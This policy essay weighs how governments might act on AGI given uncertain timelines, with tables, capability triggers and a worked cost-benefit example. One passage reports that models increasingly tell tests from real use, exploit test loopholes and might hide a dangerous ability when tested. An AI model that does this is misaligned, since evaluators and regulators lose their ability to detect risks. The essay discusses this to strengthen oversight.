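In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere. Most public debate is about guardrails, which takes for granted that somebody will build AGI. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether it wants AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

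They fear AGI that works as intended as well as AGI that fails. A machine better than most people at every mental task would probably be better at governing too. Clubs, workplaces and public agencies would have good reasons to let it make decisions, and then to let it choose their priorities. People might keep the legal power to overrule it but stop using that power, much as people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention. Democracy could end this way even if no machine rebelled and no company acted dishonestly.

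Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue AGI on their own, but this is less evident than they suggest. Democracies let private firms develop the internet and the smartphone without a vote, and elected legislatures could have intervened. But the companies building AGI describe it as a far greater change than either, and a legislature that never considers the question hasn't really consented. Executives who believe their own forecasts have little ground for objecting to a public decision, and if they don't believe them, the public has even more reason to stop relying on those executives for information.

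The argument also holds even if the dates are quite uncertain. Lazar and Pascal reported in early 2024 that the developers expected AGI in two to five years, but they base their case mainly on what the companies are trying to build. If AGI were 30 years away, people would have longer to debate whether they wanted it, and they could still reasonably object to leaving the choice to a few boards of directors.

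## What should a government do when it cannot know the date?

A legislature that took this choice away from company boards would still not know how long it had to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about the harm they do arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that achieve nothing or make things worse, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

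Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. It says that between now and 2030, AI progress could slow or stop because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

The report's own figures illustrate the dilemma. Using evidence published before December 2025, it estimated that AI agents could reliably do coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By May 2026, three months after the report came out, METR's estimate for the best model was about three hours at an 80% success rate.

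### Planning for a date

Some decisions need a date. A power station takes years to build, and the EU negotiates its budget seven years at a time. But a policy that suits one date may be wrong for another. Participants in war games in 2024 gave very different advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to Sarma and colleagues. They sort experts into groups and suggest a policy for each:

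| What the expert believes | When AGI arrives | Policy that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough if developers scale them up | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent spending on safety; preparation for rapid social change |
| Scaling helps, but AGI also needs some new methods | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady growth in government expertise; close monitoring |
| Present methods have fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Rules for narrow AI; research into varied approaches |
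| The economy will change slowly, whatever laboratories build | Views vary; economic change in the 2040s or later | Help for workers as effects appear |

A government that planned for the 2050s would have few safeguards if AGI arrived in 2029, but planning for 2029 might mean needlessly restricting useful products for decades. In a briefing paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), Oliver Stephenson writes that some measures may be essential if AGI is imminent but unnecessary or even counterproductive if AI develops gradually.

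Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. American planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is good advice for contingency plans, which can be set aside until needed, but it is less helpful for legislation, because a law imposes costs as soon as it applies.

An official date could also influence when AGI arrives. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of chip improvement became a target because companies expected to fall behind if they missed it. If the US government announced that it expected AGI in 2028, developers and rival governments might hurry to build it first.

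Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. The Pentagon's committee could ask when AGI will come and also how much a licensing law or tighter export controls would delay it.

### Waiting for a measured ability

A law can instead take effect when a model shows a particular ability. If AGI is 50 years away, such a law imposes little burden until then. Many developers already have policies of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025.

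Security and labour policies need different triggers as well as different dates. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what models can do, before anyone sells them. Help for workers can begin when wages and employment change, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to build, and governments need to have them in place before jobs are lost.

They say planners should reconsider a distant date if, for example, AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

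The first trigger does not specify a success rate. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months from METR's May estimates, it would reach two working weeks, or about 80 hours, around February 2027 at 50% success and around December 2027 at 80%. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a model could pass the threshold before anyone could confirm it. For the second trigger, the government would need figures that only the companies have.

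Tests can fail in more worrying ways. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Developers can also submit a different model for testing from the one they release. In 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the released model.

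Using several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but that could rise to nearly 20% if a model detects that it is being tested and hides the ability. Reports of incidents in real use would therefore add more than a second test of the same kind.

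A government can also put the burden of proof on developers. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A law could require such safeguards until a developer shows that a model lacks this ability. This would restrict some harmless models, which seems acceptable for biological weapons but excessive for most other risks.

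Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses, and would rather have a trigger start a reassessment. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these advances. People disagree about what a new ability means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

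That protects against a bad test, but a government can hold a review and then do nothing. For the most dangerous abilities, it would be better if temporary safeguards applied automatically while officials decide what to do. The EU's compute threshold already works a little like this, because its extra rules apply by default unless a developer successfully argues for an exception.

### Steps worth taking under any timeline

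On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, held the forum with the Future of Life Institute, and Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part. Under the meeting's rules, nobody could reveal who said what.

Participants thought existing benchmarks were poor guides to strategic risk. They proposed watching for systems that can:

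- automate a substantial part of research and development
- work on their own for long periods
- contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions

They also suggested watching for signs of increased bioweapons activity. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that the first of the three signs is already appearing, but the forum did not say what level of any sign should cause alarm.

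The participants disagreed about what AGI would be. One speaker described it as "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute". Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies unsure what was true, and a third described a system that could "automate the process of automation". On timing, the Federation of American Scientists contrasts forecasts of AGI within the decade with forecasts of ten to 20 years, and notes that some people consider the idea too incoherent or distant to deserve sustained attention from policymakers.

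Panellists were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. The government controlled the original and kept it secret, whereas private companies do most AI research and do it in many countries.

There was broad agreement on "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful however long AGI takes. Participants wanted agencies to plan for misuse, loss of control and the rapid spread of AI into sensitive areas, and to rehearse those plans in war games. The Federation then drew up six policy options, which the participants did not necessarily endorse:

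- definitions and warning signs based on what systems can do
- government capacity to test advanced AI and set safety standards
- war games and contingency plans
- secure channels through which developers can report incidents and risks
- a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer work with allies, especially those that help make AI chips

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, helped pay for the event, so the agreement on early planning is not very surprising. The case for war games is still strong, because they are cheap and officials would learn who is responsible when an AI agent attacks a hospital. Such an attack could happen long before AGI.

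Governments might regret the other options. Protecting companies from punishment might encourage them to report more incidents, but it could also shelter negligent ones. A coordination centre could duplicate the work of existing agencies. None of the six options would by itself let the government stop a dangerous system. Examiners might identify such a system and officials might know whom to call, but they would still need a legal power to suspend development, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

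These steps also depend on the date more than their name suggests. A testing institute that needs three years to hire its staff will be of little use if AGI arrives in two. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they propose might not be ready if the shortest timelines prove right, and they recommend starting immediately with whatever takes the least time.

Better forecasting is one of those preparations. Five of their eight recommendations concern the evidence behind forecasts, and they identify these gaps:

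| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| No AGI forecast has come true, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust | Tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away |
| Small teams build influential models that outsiders rarely check | Independent replication and competing models |
| Benchmarks become too easy, or their questions leak | Permanent examiners outside the laboratories, with new and secret questions |
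| Few models connect AI's abilities to economic change | Data on adoption and productivity, with more economists involved |
| Governments have no early warning of rapid progress | Standard measures of how much AI research AI does |

Some evidence suggests that short-term tournaments would help. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both machine learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters were still too cautious. A government could give more weight to forecasters who learn from their mistakes, although skill at predicting next year's test scores may not extend to predicting AGI.

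### When forecasters can agree on a law

Suppose Congress can pass a safety law at the start of January 2027, but the law would take effect 18 months later because a regulator has to write detailed rules. It would start protecting people in July 2028. If Congress waited 18 months for better evidence, the same law would not take effect until January 2030, leaving people without its protection from July 2028 to the end of 2029.

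Vera and Tom, the invented forecasters, have the same median, but Tom gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2029 and Vera gives it 3%. If they spread those chances evenly, Tom sees a 15% chance that AGI arrives in the first 18 months, before the law applies, and a 15% chance in the next 18, when the law could help. Vera sees a 1.5% chance for each period.

The remaining numbers are invented too. Suppose that without the law, AGI would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, soon after it arrived, and that the law would prevent a tenth of that.

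expected harm avoided = chance of arrival while the law adds protection × harm × share prevented

Tom: 0.15 × $1 trillion × 0.1 = $15 billion

Vera: 0.015 × $1 trillion × 0.1 = $1.5 billion

If acting early costs $1 billion, Tom and Vera both support the law. If it costs $5 billion, Tom supports the law and Vera prefers to wait. At $20 billion, both prefer to wait. The next table also varies the harm.

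| Harm without the law | Harm avoided, Tom | Harm avoided, Vera | Law costs $1 billion | Law costs $5 billion | Law costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion | Only Tom acts | Both wait | Both wait |
| $1 trillion | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | Both act | Only Tom acts | Both wait |
| $10 trillion | $150 billion | $15 billion | Both act | Both act | Only Tom acts |

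They disagree only when the law would cost between 1.5% and 15% of the harm it would prevent. Outside that range, Congress can act or wait without deciding which of them is right. The calculation doesn't use their median dates, so a forecaster who expected AGI in 2070 but gave the same 1.5% for those 18 months would make the same decision as Vera.

The calculation also shows why people with very different timelines support cheap precautions. Suppose a testing programme costs $50 million, takes the same time to set up, and prevents only 1% of the $1 trillion harm. Even Vera would expect it to avoid $150 million of harm, three times its cost.

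Tom also worries that AGI may arrive before the law applies. If the regulator could finish the rules in three months, the law would protect people for another 15 months. That would be worth $12.5 billion to Tom and $1.25 billion to Vera, almost as much as passing the law now instead of in 18 months.

The table leaves out a benefit of waiting, which is that Congress might write a better law in 2028. Waiting could be better if the later law would prevent twice as much harm and Congress would never amend the early one. Congress can reduce the risk of keeping a weaker law by making the early one expire unless members vote to renew it.

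### Can a tiny chance justify anything?

If the possible harm is large enough, the formula would recommend almost any law. Suppose we valued human extinction at $10 quadrillion. A law that prevented a tenth of that harm would be worth $1 billion even if the chance of needing it were one in a million. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people could defend any additional spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

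The objection is decisive when the chances are that small. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented event from a one-in-a-billion chance. The law might also be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, for instance by crippling AI tools that defend against attacks.

It is much weaker when the chance is 1.5%. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is hardly alarmist, gave figures that imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Spread evenly, that would be about 2.5 percentage points every 18 months, though the experts presumably think AGI is less likely to arrive in the next few years than later. A government should still compare AI safety with other uses of the money, such as preparing for pandemics.

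### Incumbents and rival countries

Early rules could suppress competition, as Representative Knott feared, and restrictions on open models could leave a few laboratories with more power. These harms are easy to overlook because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

Exempting small developers from testing would help them compete, but a model that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. The government could pay for the tests instead. Small companies would avoid much of the fixed cost, and examiners would still examine their most dangerous models.

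The effect on competition with China depends on what the two countries are competing for. Participants in the Capitol forum cautioned against assuming that both were racing to AGI. They thought China put more emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries, and that cheap, adequate systems could bring large advantages. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely over those that invented it. If this is true of AI, rules for only the most advanced models would hurt American competitiveness relatively little, while rules that slowed AI adoption in hospitals and factories would hurt it more.

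If AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, delaying the most advanced models would cost far more. The cost of the law therefore also depends on the forecast. Tom thinks AGI is ten times as likely as Vera does to arrive in the months when the law would help, but he might still oppose the law if he put its cost at $20 billion, while Vera might support it if she put the cost at $1 billion.

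Some safety measures largely avoid this problem. The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants at the forum worried that countries might take dangerous steps to get ahead in AI, or that using AI in cyber operations and military decisions might lead them into a conflict by mistake. The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could reduce the risk of accidental conflict without slowing either country down.
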